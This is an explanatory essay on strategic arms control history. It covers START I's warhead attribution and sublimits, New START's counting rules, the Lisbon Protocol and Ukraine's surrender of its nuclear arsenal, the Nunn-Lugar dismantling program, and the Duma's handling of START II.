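The throw-weight ceiling was meant to limit what Soviet missiles might carry later. In 1990 the Soviet Union had about 700 kilograms of throw-weight for each attributed missile warhead, while the United States had under 300. Less efficient Soviet designs probably explain some of the difference, but a missile with spare lifting power can carry extra warheads. Reischauer (1991), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, warned the Senate that the Soviet Union might break out of a treaty by quickly adding warheads to its large missiles. START I reduced that risk but didn't remove it, because the Soviet Union could keep just over half its throw-weight.

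The limit on mobile ICBMs was a compromise. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began to deploy the single-warhead SS-25 on trucks and the ten-warhead SS-24 on trains. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States first proposed a ban because it could not find and target these missiles in a war. Some Americans also doubted that the United States could count the missiles in peacetime, and feared that the Soviet Union would hide spares and use them to reload its launchers. The Soviet Union refused a ban, so the treaty capped the warheads on mobile missiles and limited spares to 250 missiles and 110 launchers. A ban would have had a drawback for the United States too, because a country whose missiles are hard to find has less reason to fire first.

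The limit of 4,900 restricted missile warheads more tightly than bomber weapons. A ballistic missile arrives within about half an hour and nobody can call it back, whereas a bomber takes hours, can turn round and has to get past air defences, so American negotiators considered bombers less dangerous in a crisis. A country that wanted its full 6,000 warheads had to have at least 1,100 attributed to bombers. The United States already had 2,353 attributed to its bombers in 1990, but the Soviet Union had only 855.

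All these limits constrained the Soviet Union more than the United States, which had no heavy ICBMs or missiles on mobile launchers and was below the throw-weight limit.

### Counting warheads by type under START I

START I assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, in most cases the largest number that a missile of that type had carried in a test. The parties multiplied this figure by the number of deployed missiles. The 500 Minuteman III missiles of 1990 counted as 1,500 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association. This made checking fairly easy, because inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more than its assigned number.

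The two governments had to bargain over some of these numbers. In 1987 they had agreed to count the Soviet SS-N-18 submarine missile as seven warheads. In late 1990 the Soviet Union announced that it had cut every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the platforms that held seven. Under the treaty, each missile counted as three, but the difference, 896 warheads, counted toward the 1,250 that the Soviet Union was allowed to remove from its existing missiles.

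New missiles needed another rule, since a government could have tested a large missile with only a few warheads to get a low warhead count. START I set the minimum count at 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it. The official American commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, gives the example of a missile that can lift 1,100 kilograms and has a 100-kilogram reentry vehicle. Forty percent of 1,100 is 440, and dividing that by 100 gives 4.4, so the missile counts as at least four warheads. Modern missiles use about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs used less.

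START I deliberately undercounted the warheads on bombers, but only within limits. According to the State Department's treaty text, each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, even if it carried 20 missiles. Each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight warheads, although it could carry up to 16. Any bombers beyond those numbers counted at their full load, a concession to Soviet complaints about undercounting. A bomber equipped only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry 16 or more.

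The counting rule for cruise missiles alone could leave 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons uncounted. Reischauer estimated that the United States could keep more than 10,000 strategic warheads under the ceiling of 6,000.

### How the sublimits disappeared

SORT was the first to drop the separate limits on particular types of weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, Douglas Feith, the American under secretary of defense for policy, told a Senate committee in February 2002 that he saw "no reason to try to dictate the size and composition of Russia's strategic forces". The administration wanted the same freedom for its own forces, and SORT gave it to both sides.

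New START restored detailed definitions but not the sublimits. Article II of the *New START Treaty* sets only overall ceilings of 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each country chooses the make-up of its own force within those ceilings, an arrangement known as freedom to mix.

In *New START* (2010), Steven Pifer explained why American negotiators no longer wanted sublimits. The Cold War was over, and neither side felt it needed to influence how the other structured its forces. The SS-18, Russia's heavy ICBM, was ageing, and the factory that had built it was now in independent Ukraine, so Pifer expected Russia to give up heavy ICBMs without any American concession. Russia had also built far fewer mobile missiles than the United States had once feared.

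Years of data from START I supported the last point. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Soviet Union had produced dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, while Russia was adding fewer than ten. The United States had tracked mobile missiles in and out of the Russian force for 15 years and was much more confident of its count. It also no longer thought it plausible that Russian crews would reload their launchers in the field during a nuclear war. The rules on mobile missiles affected only Russia's forces, and Russia pressed to loosen them. The United States agreed that missiles able to survive an attack made the balance more stable.

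The new counting rule mattered most to the United States. The US Navy put different numbers of warheads on different Trident missiles, but START I counted nearly every missile as if it carried a full load. According to Pifer, the United States had about 2,200 warheads deployed in July 2009, but START I's rules counted more than 5,900. New START avoided this overcount by counting the actual number of warheads on each missile.

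That method would not work for bombers, because neither country routinely kept nuclear weapons on them, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. The negotiators settled on counting each bomber as one warhead. American officials told Kristensen that the United States had wanted to count the actual weapons, but that Russia refused to allow inspections of the bunkers where it stored them.

### One force counted under both treaties

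A hypothetical force has 100 Minuteman III missiles and 20 B-52H bombers. Each missile carries one warhead, but START I attributes three to it. Each bomber is equipped to carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles and is among the first 150 of its kind.

| | 100 Minuteman III missiles | 20 B-52H bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted under START I | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Warheads counted under New START | 100 | 20 | 120 |
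| Weapons on board on an ordinary day | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Weapons on board with the bombers loaded | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Most weapons the force could carry | 300 | 400 | 700 |

Counting the same force under New START's rules instead of START I's lowers the warhead total by 380, or 76 percent. Missiles account for 200 of the difference and bombers for 180. START I's total matches the number of weapons on board when the bombers are loaded, but only because it counts 200 too many on the missiles and 200 too few on the bombers. New START's total is close to the number on board on an ordinary day and far below what the force could deliver after some preparation. Both treaties count 120 deployed delivery vehicles.

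Kristensen estimated in 2010 that the United States deployed about 2,100 strategic warheads and Russia about 2,600. Under New START's rules, those forces would count as about 1,650 and 1,740 warheads.

### Were simpler limits better?

Fewer limits left the negotiators with less to argue about. In *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny says about 100 issues were still open in mid-June 1991, six weeks before START I was signed. Three of the four major obstacles he lists concerned sublimits or attributed warheads: the heavy missiles, a Soviet attempt to count the SS-24 as five warheads instead of ten while keeping the surplus, and the definition of a "new type" of missile, in which the Soviet Union refused to include throw-weight.

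New START did not need that definition. Pifer explains that START I had used it to stop a country from putting several warheads on a missile that counted as carrying only one. Once inspectors could check how many warheads a missile actually carried, a country that added warheads just had to count them. Dropping attribution therefore made some of the rules that protected it unnecessary.

The START I talks took nine years, while Obama and Medvedev signed New START a year after announcing negotiations. Simpler limits can explain only part of that difference. The negotiators of 2009 could also borrow START I's definitions and inspection methods, and their governments were on much better terms.

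Freedom to mix also suited two forces that had grown different. The United States had plenty of missiles and carried most of its warheads on submarines. Russia was building few missiles and loaded them close to capacity. When both met the New START deadline in February 2018, Russia declared 2.7 warheads for each deployed missile or bomber and the United States 2.1. A limit on warheads per missile would have constrained Russia most, and a much lower limit on delivery vehicles the United States. The treaty largely avoided both constraints, which made it easier to accept but less demanding. The State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010) presented the freedom to structure American forces as a benefit of the treaty.

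Russia used its freedom to deploy new land-based missiles with several warheads each, which START II would have banned. These share the SS-18's weakness on a smaller scale, because each puts several warheads in one place and can threaten several targets. New START's total of 1,550 limited how many warheads Russia could deploy but not how many it could concentrate on its ICBMs. Pifer's forecast about heavy missiles also proved wrong, because Russia developed a new one, the Sarmat. Keeping START I's ban on new heavy types would have prohibited it, but in 2010 the negotiators saw little reason to spend bargaining power on a weapon that seemed to be going out of use.

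Critics complained even more about the bomber rule. Kristensen calculated that it would leave about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted. The 36 bombers at Russia's Engels air base would count as 36 warheads, although hundreds of weapons might be stored there. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* made a similar objection to the official claim of a one-third cut. A country already at the bottom of SORT's range, 1,700 warheads, would have to remove only 150 to reach 1,550, and because of the bomber rule it might not have to remove any.

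Supporters replied that bombers are slow and a treaty should favour them over missiles. Obama administration officials made this argument, which had also been the reason for START I's discount. But New START dropped START I's separate limit on missile warheads. If a country had 40 bombers with ten weapons each and every weapon counted, the bombers would use up 400 of its 1,550 warheads and leave 1,150 for missiles. Under New START, they would use up only 40 and leave 1,510. The discount could therefore allow more warheads on the fast missiles it was supposed to discourage. Even so, 1,510 is far below the 4,900 missile warheads that START I allowed.

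Verification does not fully explain why the negotiators chose one warhead per bomber. Kristensen asked why they had not used ten, as START I did for American bombers, or twelve, roughly the middle of what American and Russian bombers could carry. Neither number would have required inspecting bunkers, but both would have forced the two governments to make larger cuts or announce a higher ceiling.

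The rule also removed an incentive to move weapons away from bomber bases. Under SORT, the United States counted the bombs and cruise missiles stored at its bomber bases, and it had moved large numbers of them to central storage to lower its total. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons were stored at its base.

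## How did START I survive the Soviet break-up, and who paid for the dismantling?

The Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991 and dissolved that December, leaving its strategic weapons in four countries: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The four jointly took over the treaty's obligations, and all except Russia agreed to give up every nuclear weapon on their territory. Ukraine held out longest and got reactor fuel, debt relief and written security assurances in exchange for giving up its weapons. The United States paid for much of the dismantling.

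### The weapons outside Russia

The figures below come from Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* (2011), a history of the negotiations by a former American ambassador to Ukraine who took part in them.

| | Missiles | Heavy bombers | Warheads the missiles could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 130 SS-19 and 46 SS-24 | 44 | 1,240 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 | About 40 | 1,040 |
| Belarus | 81 SS-25 | None | 81 |

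Russia had the rest, roughly 2,000 missiles and bombers going by the Soviet declaration of September 1990. About a quarter of the Soviet missile warheads were outside Russia. Counting the cruise missiles for its bombers, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also had at least 3,000 shorter-range (tactical) nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*.

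START I could hardly have worked without Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. A third of the SS-18s, the heavy missiles it was meant to halve, were in Kazakhstan. If the treaty had bound only Russia, more than 2,300 missile warheads would have been outside any limit.

It was also unclear who controlled the weapons. In December 1991, eleven former Soviet republics agreed to keep the strategic forces under a joint command. The Russian president would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The joint command soon failed, and missile officers in Ukraine began swearing loyalty to the new state. The Russian and Ukrainian governments both said that neither could launch the missiles in Ukraine on its own. In the autumn of 1993, American officials learned that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the warheads stored there. They had assumed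 the guards were Russian. The Russian military seemed unworried, though it had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

Some officials in the Bush administration thought a Ukrainian nuclear force might protect Ukraine against a resurgent Russia. But James Baker, the secretary of state, wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union, and nobody in the government chose to oppose him.

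### The Lisbon Protocol

In January 1992 American diplomats suggested two ways to rescue the treaty. The United States could sign a protocol with Russia and leave Russia to deal with its neighbours, or all five countries could sign one together. Russia preferred the bilateral protocol, but the other three wanted to be full parties, and Ukraine especially wanted recognition as a successor to the Soviet Union. The United States gave Russia some time to reach an arrangement with its neighbours. When it became clear that Russia could not, American officials took over and drafted a protocol for all five.

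The five governments signed the protocol in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. The US State Department's *Lisbon Protocol* redefines "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" in START I to mean the four successor states, and the Soviet "national territory" to mean their combined territories. It also commits Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time".

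The leaders of those three countries each promised, in letters to President Bush, to eliminate all the nuclear weapons on their territory within START I's seven-year reduction period. The protocol itself sets no deadline for this. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the letters with the protocol's text. Belarus made its promise conditional on Russia being ready to take the weapons. President Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine asked for international monitoring to ensure that nobody built new weapons from the old warheads.

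The protocol also set no separate quotas for individual states under START I's ceilings, according to the official American commentary (in the Federation of American Scientists' copy). After seven years, all the weapons START I had allowed the Soviet Union would be in Russia, and its neighbours would have none.

This arrangement gave each neighbour a way to delay the reductions. The seven years would begin only when START I entered into force, which required all five countries to ratify it. In November 1992, Russia's parliament approved START I on condition that Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until all three neighbours had joined the NPT. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (1995), Belarus joined in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994. Ukraine, the only neighbour still outside the NPT, could therefore block every other party's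 reductions.

### What Ukraine got for its warheads

Ukraine had declared its intention to be free of nuclear weapons in July 1990, when memories of the Chornobyl reactor disaster were still fresh. Soon after independence, though, its officials considered keeping some. Senior officers of the rocket army in Ukraine told them that the country had no nuclear test site and would need a way to make tritium, a gas that boosts a warhead's explosion and decays over time. They also said that many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service lives by the end of the 1990s, and that building the industry to maintain and replace them would cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions.

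Ukraine's government concluded in a review that the country should give up the weapons, but never published the review. Pifer suggests that publishing it might have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position. The weapons were losing value every year, so Ukraine had good reason to trade them away while other governments still feared it might keep them.

Ukraine wanted security guarantees, help paying for demolition, and a say in how Russia dismantled the warheads. It also wanted payment for the highly enriched uranium inside them, which Russia could dilute and turn into fuel for power reactors.

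Russia and Ukraine nearly settled the matter themselves in September 1993, when Kravchuk and President Boris Yeltsin met at Massandra, in Crimea. They announced that Russia would take all the warheads within two years of Ukrainian ratification and return the uranium as fuel. The deal collapsed almost at once. Critics in Kyiv said Kravchuk had conceded too much, and the two governments quarrelled because a Ukrainian adviser had deleted the word "all".

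On 18 November 1993 the Rada, Ukraine's parliament, ratified START I with conditions that removed most of its force. The Rada claimed ownership of the weapons, rejected the commitment to join the NPT quickly, and demanded guarantees and money. It also held that Ukraine had to eliminate only 36 percent of its launchers and 42 percent of its warheads. These were the percentages by which START I required the Soviet Union as a whole to cut its delivery vehicles and attributed warheads. The Rada was in effect reading the treaty as a proportional cut for each successor state. The protocol set no national quotas, which left some room for that reading, but Kravchuk had promised in his letter to eliminate all the weapons.

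The United States then became fully involved in the negotiations. On 14 January 1994, Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Two of the promises were too awkward to publish, so the presidents put them in private letters.

| Who promised | What | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | To send all its strategic warheads to Russia and join the NPT | Statement and annex |
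| Ukraine | To finish sending them by 1 June 1996 | Private letter |
| Russia | To supply reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in the strategic warheads | Statement and annex |
| Russia | To pay for the uranium in tactical warheads that had already left Ukraine | Private letter |
| United States | At least $175 million to help Ukraine dismantle its weapons, and a $60 million advance to Russia | Statement and annex |
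| United States and Russia, joined by Britain | Security assurances once Ukraine had joined the NPT and START I was in force | Statement |

The letters solved a political problem on each side. Kravchuk did not want to tell the Rada that the warheads would be gone long before START I's deadline. Russia feared that other former republics would ask for money too. It later agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's gas debt in return for the tactical warheads. Strobe Talbott, an American negotiator, had pointed out that Russia had little prospect of collecting this debt.

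Ukraine and Russia exchanged strategic warheads for fuel in instalments. Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads in the first ten months, and Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. In February the two governments agreed on monthly schedules for the rest. Either side could have stopped if the other did, with only a few weeks' deliveries at risk. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994. Despite some delays and a late argument over the debt, the last two trains departed on 31 May 1996, a day before the private deadline.

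The Rada dropped its conditions on START I in February 1994, by 260 votes to 3, and voted that November to join the NPT. But the resolution to join again called Ukraine an owner of nuclear weapons, and Russia refused to accept it. American diplomats proposed that Ukraine attach a note stating that it was joining without nuclear weapons. The Americans and Ukrainians agreed on the wording only hours before the presidents met in Budapest on 5 December 1994.

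In Budapest, Ukraine joined the NPT, START I entered into force, and the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. Russia, the United States and Britain confirmed that they would respect Ukraine's existing borders and refrain from using force or economic coercion against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked in alliance with a nuclear power. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three would seek action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. For any other breach, the memorandum provided only that the signatories would consult.

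Its weakness was deliberate. Baker had agreed to offer assurances only if they repeated commitments the United States had already made elsewhere. Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that would need Senate approval.

### What the American money bought

The United States paid for the dismantling through the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, usually called Nunn-Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Congress passed the original law in November 1991, a few weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. The law let the Pentagon divert up to $400 million from its existing budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Congress then provided around $400 million in most years. By January 1994 the United States had promised the four successor states nearly $800 million.

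American officials used the timing of the aid as leverage. At first they refused to help Ukraine until the Rada approved both the Lisbon Protocol and membership of the NPT. In June 1993 they offered to start as soon as Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles, which its government could do without a vote in the Rada.

Each recipient country first signed an umbrella agreement with the United States, covering matters such as taxes, legal liability and American access to the sites. Ukraine signed its agreement in October 1993. Separate agreements then covered particular jobs, such as demolishing silos. The Pentagon mostly supplied equipment and services instead of cash. It often hired American firms, which employed local companies to do the cutting and blasting. American officials had the right to check how the recipients used the equipment.

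The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the official tally of the program's work up to 31 May 2013. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has also published these figures.

| | Starting stock, about 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| ICBMs | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| ICBM silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
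| Mobile ICBM launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Heavy bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Submarine missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Submarine launch tubes | 728 | 492 | 612 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |

The official percentages measure progress toward the program's targets, so they look somewhat better than percentages of the starting stock would. For example, the program had eliminated 76 percent of the silos it planned to eliminate, but 60 percent of those that existed. The figure for "deactivated" warheads can also mislead, because deactivating a warhead means taking it off its missile or bomber, not necessarily dismantling it. Russia let Ukrainian experts watch it dismantle the warheads from Ukraine, but did not want to discuss the details in front of Americans.

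Warhead deactivation was nearly complete years before the final tally. Lugar reported 6,564 warheads deactivated by the end of 2004, in a statement published by the Acronym Institute (2005), and 7,599 in a 2010 update in *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*. The total rose by only 17 after that. Between 2010 and 2013, the number of ICBMs destroyed rose by 135, while the number of silos destroyed did not change.

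The program also paid for security. It upgraded 24 nuclear weapons storage sites and helped replace Russia's paper records of its weapons with an electronic inventory, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. It paid for more than 600 shipments that took warheads to safer storage or to be dismantled. The US Department of Energy ran related projects to protect nuclear material and shut down reactors that made plutonium for weapons.

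In October 2012 Russia said it would not renew its umbrella agreement with the United States on the existing terms. The agreement lapsed in June 2013, and the Pentagon's work on Russian missiles and submarines stopped. That left the program 362 ICBMs and 162 mobile launchers short of its targets for 2018. Some cooperation on nuclear materials continued under a narrower agreement, until Russia stopped most of it at the end of 2014.

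### Did the aid pay for new Russian weapons?

Critics of the program argued that it freed Russian money for new weapons. If the United States paid to cut up an old submarine, Russia could spend what it saved on a new missile. To guard against this, the 1991 law made aid depend on a presidential certification that the recipient was committed to investing its own resources in dismantling, to forgoing replacements for the weapons it destroyed, and to forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defence needs. But a recipient can easily make such commitments, and it is hard to check whether it is keeping them.

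The objection works only if Russia would otherwise have paid for the demolition itself, which is doubtful for the early 1990s. Russia badly wanted the warheads in Ukraine, but its Ministry of Atomic Energy could not afford to start producing the fuel it owed in return. The United States had to advance the $60 million, which it later deducted from its payments for Russian uranium. American spending on silos in Ukraine did not save Russia much either, because Russia had accepted that the silos and missiles there were in practice Ukrainian property, so Ukraine had to bear the cost of destroying them.

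Russian production points the same way. Russia was adding so few mobile missiles that any money the program released cannot have paid for many.

In the late 1990s Russia did add to its forces in a cheaper way, by acquiring some of Ukraine's SS-19 missiles and heavy bombers, mostly in exchange for writing off more Ukrainian debt. Ukraine counted these weapons as eliminated because they had left its territory. Russia was acquiring old strategic weapons while the United States paid to destroy others like them. This is awkward for the program's defenders, though Russia's reliance on debt relief suggests it was still short of cash.

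The criticism is stronger for the 2000s, when higher oil prices had restored the Russian government's finances. In 2004 alone the program destroyed 41 SS-18 missiles and 22 of their silos. By then Russia could probably have paid for at least part of that work, so some of the American money may well have replaced Russian money.

### Would Russia have dismantled the weapons anyway?

Much of the reduction would have happened without American money. Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed fairly readily to give up their weapons, and by the end of 1994 Russia had taken back all 40 bombers from Kazakhstan and 45 of the 81 missiles from Belarus. The last tactical warheads left Ukraine in May 1992, before any dismantling aid arrived there. Russia also cut far more than START I required, finishing 464 delivery vehicles below the final ceiling, largely because its missiles were ageing.

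Ukraine is the best evidence on the other side. Its 176 silos would have counted as loaded until they were destroyed. If they had still been intact at the December 2001 deadline, they would have added 1,240 attributed warheads to Russia's 5,518, for a total of 6,758 against a ceiling of 6,000. Russia would have had to cut the excess from its own forces or break the treaty.

Ukraine could not destroy the silos on time by itself. Its economy was shrinking sharply, and the Rada had made help with the cost a condition of giving up the weapons. Even with American money, Ukraine did not blow up its last silo until October 2001, weeks before the deadline.

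The program probably had little influence on how many missiles Russia wanted to keep. Its clearest effects were to make Ukraine's agreement affordable and to speed up the destruction of retired weapons.

### The bargain after 2014

In 2009, Russia and the United States jointly reaffirmed the assurances given in Budapest and said they would outlast START I, as UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine once held 1900 nuclear warheads* (2025) notes. Russia broke those promises when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Western governments imposed sanctions and sent Ukraine weapons and training, but Aberystwyth University's *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees* (2025) points out that this neither stopped the aggression nor guaranteed Ukraine's security.

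The consultation clause worked once, in 2003, when American diplomats helped settle a dispute between Russia and Ukraine over Tuzla Island in the Black Sea. It failed in the more serious crisis of 2014, when Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, declined to attend the consultations planned in Paris.

People who negotiated the bargain disagree with some later critics about whether they should have foreseen this. Averre (2026) interviewed Pifer and Leonid Kuchma, who signed the memorandum as Ukraine's president, for *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*. Pifer recalled telling the Ukrainians that the United States would not send troops but would "do things" if Russia broke its word. The two sides never discussed what those things would be, because Yeltsin accepted Ukraine's independence and borders. Kuchma said he could not have foreseen how Russia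 would change under Vladimir Putin.

Soldatenko (2025) argues in *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum* that Ukraine recognized the danger from Russia. Russia's parliament claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol in 1993, during the talks. Ukrainian diplomats repeatedly asked for stronger commitments and drafted a treaty that would have bound its signatories to help Ukraine and impose sanctions on an aggressor. They settled for less because Ukraine was poor and under pressure from both Russia and the United States. This seems the better account of Ukraine's position, though it doesn't show that anyone expected a full invasion.

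Lawyers still dispute whether the memorandum is binding. The English text offers "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian texts use the word for "guarantees". American negotiators had all three delegations confirm that the word carried the weaker English meaning. But Soldatenko argues that all the language versions are equally valid, and that the Ukrainian text also uses the language of a treaty. He thinks the drafters deliberately left the legal status vague so that the Rada could believe it was getting a binding document while the nuclear powers could later deny that it was binding.

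A clearer legal status for the assurances would have made Russia's breach more serious, but it wouldn't have obliged anyone to defend Ukraine. *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, compares Ukraine with Belarus and Kazakhstan, which also received assurances. It blames the design of the assurances as well as Russia's conduct, arguing that without a means of enforcement they cannot protect a country, whatever policy it follows afterwards. Ukraine could enforce the fuel deal by holding back the next trainload of warheads, but it had none left after June 1996.

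People still disagree about whether Ukraine should have given up the weapons. Clinton said in 2023 that he regretted helping persuade it to do so. On the memorandum's anniversary in December 2026, he wrote that "Ukrainians kept their word" and could expect the other signatories to do the same, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026). Pifer still thinks the choice was right, because most of the facilities for maintaining the weapons were in Russia and a nuclear Ukraine would have had few friends in the West. Soldatenko cites the historians Serhii Plokhii and Marie Sarotte, who consider the technical obstacles less important in the long run because Ukraine had uranium deposits and was skilled at building missiles.

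Keeping even part of the arsenal would also have harmed arms control. Russia would not have let START I enter into force, so no treaty would have governed the reductions of the following seven years.

Ukraine's demands in the current peace talks reflect this experience. Kuchma told Averre that any new arrangement must specify "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances".

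## Why did START II fail while SORT took effect with little verification?

START II would have made Russia give up its most important missiles, and Russia's parliament took so long to accept this that a dispute over missile defence kept the treaty from taking effect. SORT required little that the two governments weren't already planning. It also didn't need its own verification at first, because START I's inspections still had more than seven years to run.

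### What START II required

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993. The treaty limited each side to 4,250 attributed warheads by December 2001 and 3,500 by January 2003, according to the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (*START II Treaty*). It states these limits as ranges, such as 3,000 to 3,500 for 2003, but a country at the top of the range complied.

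Under START II, neither side would have been allowed any ICBM with more than one warhead after the second deadline. START I halved the number of heavy SS-18s, and START II would have removed the rest.

Two exceptions in START II would have lowered Russia's costs. Russia could have refitted up to 90 SS-18 silos for smaller missiles instead of destroying them. It could also have kept 105 six-warhead SS-19s by removing five warheads from each, although START I let a country remove no more than four from any missile.

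START II could not enter into force before START I did, so Ukraine's long holdout delayed both treaties. When START I took effect in December 1994, almost two years after START II was signed, neither the United States nor Russia had ratified START II.

### Why the ban cost Russia more

Russia had most of its missile warheads on ICBMs that carried several each, while the United States had most of its warheads on submarines. START II let submarine missiles keep carrying several warheads each, up to a total of 1,750.

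The ban also affected the two ICBM forces differently. The main American missile, the Minuteman III, carried three warheads, so the Air Force could remove two and keep the missile. Russia's SS-18s and SS-24s carried ten each. START II did not let Russia remove any warheads from an SS-18 and let it remove only four from an SS-24, which would have left six, so Russia would have had to scrap both types.

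Russia would then have needed hundreds of new single-warhead missiles to stay near the ceiling. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the defence committee of the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, estimated that it would need 500 to 700, at a cost of $40 billion to $50 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma*. Russia had planned to build up to 30 such missiles a year but was building fewer than ten, so 500 would have taken more than 50 years at that rate.

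The Congressional Research Service later sketched the forces Russia might have had under each treaty.

| Russian forces | Under START I | Possible under START II | Possible under SORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 472 | 805 | 300 |
| Warheads on ICBMs | 2,018 | 805 | 900 |
| Submarine missiles | 288 | 228 | 96 |
| Bombers | 79 | 78 | 65 |
| All warheads | 4,864 | 3,253 | 2,064 |

On these figures, Russia would have had to add 333 ICBMs to end up with a third fewer warheads. Most analysts thought it could not afford such a force. Without the new missiles, Russia would have fallen to around 1,500 warheads while the United States kept 3,500.

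Russian critics also complained that the United States could rebuild its force more easily if the treaty collapsed. Two of them calculated that it would have about 2,000 warheads in storage, ready to reload onto its missiles. That figure is plausible, since the American plan to take two warheads off each of 500 Minuteman IIIs and leave five on each of 336 Trident missiles that could carry eight would have removed 2,008 warheads. START II also dropped START I's requirement to destroy the old warhead platforms on heavily downloaded missiles, which would have made reloading easier.

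Yeltsin's ministers mostly accepted that START II favoured the United States but argued that Russia would be worse off without it. Russia's missiles were wearing out and it could not replace them all, while the United States could afford to stay at START I's level. Only a treaty would bring American forces down too. Opponents replied that Russia could keep the SS-18s in service longer and put three warheads on each new SS-27 instead of one. This would have been much cheaper than building hundreds of single-warhead missiles, but START II would have prohibited it.

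### The attempted repair at Helsinki

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin tried to meet the Russian objections in Helsinki in March 1997. Their *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, outlined a START III treaty with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads by the end of 2007. The lower ceiling would have spared Russia from building hundreds of missiles just to match the United States. START III was also to include measures for destroying warheads, which would have addressed the complaint about reloading.

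The presidents also moved START II's final deadline from January 2003 to the end of 2007. A protocol signed that September made this change and moved the interim deadline from 2001 to 2004, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Russian officials told the Duma that the missiles Russia had to destroy would reach the end of their service lives by 2007 anyway. So that the United States would not have to wait until then, both sides committed to deactivating those weapons by the end of 2003, by removing their warheads or by another agreed method.

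One weakness of the repair was that negotiations on START III would begin only once START II was in force, so Russia had to accept START II's ban first and trust the United States to negotiate afterwards. Russian critics doubted that the United States would, since START II already suited it so well.

The new deadline also needed the approval of the US Senate, which had consented to the original treaty in January 1996. Before the Helsinki agreements, only Russia's approval was still needed for START II. The Carnegie Endowment's *Strategic Arms Control* (1997) noted that the agreements had moved the "goal posts" for ratification.

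### The Duma's conditions

The Duma began considering START II in 1995 but was often more interested in its quarrels with Yeltsin. In June 1998, fewer than 50 deputies attended a meeting on the treaty, though the organisers had expected more than 150. The Duma then put off votes after American and British air strikes on Iraq that December and again when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999. Yeltsin resigned at the end of 1999. His successor, Vladimir Putin, pressed for approval, and the Duma voted for the treaty on 14 April 2000 by 288 to 131, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START II*.

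By then the main obstacle was missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide defences and allowed each country one site with up to 100 interceptors. In January 1999 the United States announced that it would seek changes to the treaty so that it could build a limited national defence. Russian deputies linked this plan to the ban on multiple-warhead ICBMs, because putting several warheads on each missile is a cheap way to overwhelm a defence. Yuri Maslyukov, a Communist politician, warned that Russia might have as few as 300 warheads by 2010, at which point even a modest defence could put its ability to retaliate in doubt.

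The Duma therefore attached conditions, which the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* gives in translation. Article 2 of the Russian law allowed Russia to leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Article 9 barred Russia from exchanging instruments of ratification until the United States had ratified the START II protocol and several ABM agreements, all from September 1997. The ABM agreements dealt with which states had inherited the Soviet Union's place in the ABM Treaty and which defences against shorter-range missiles the treaty allowed.

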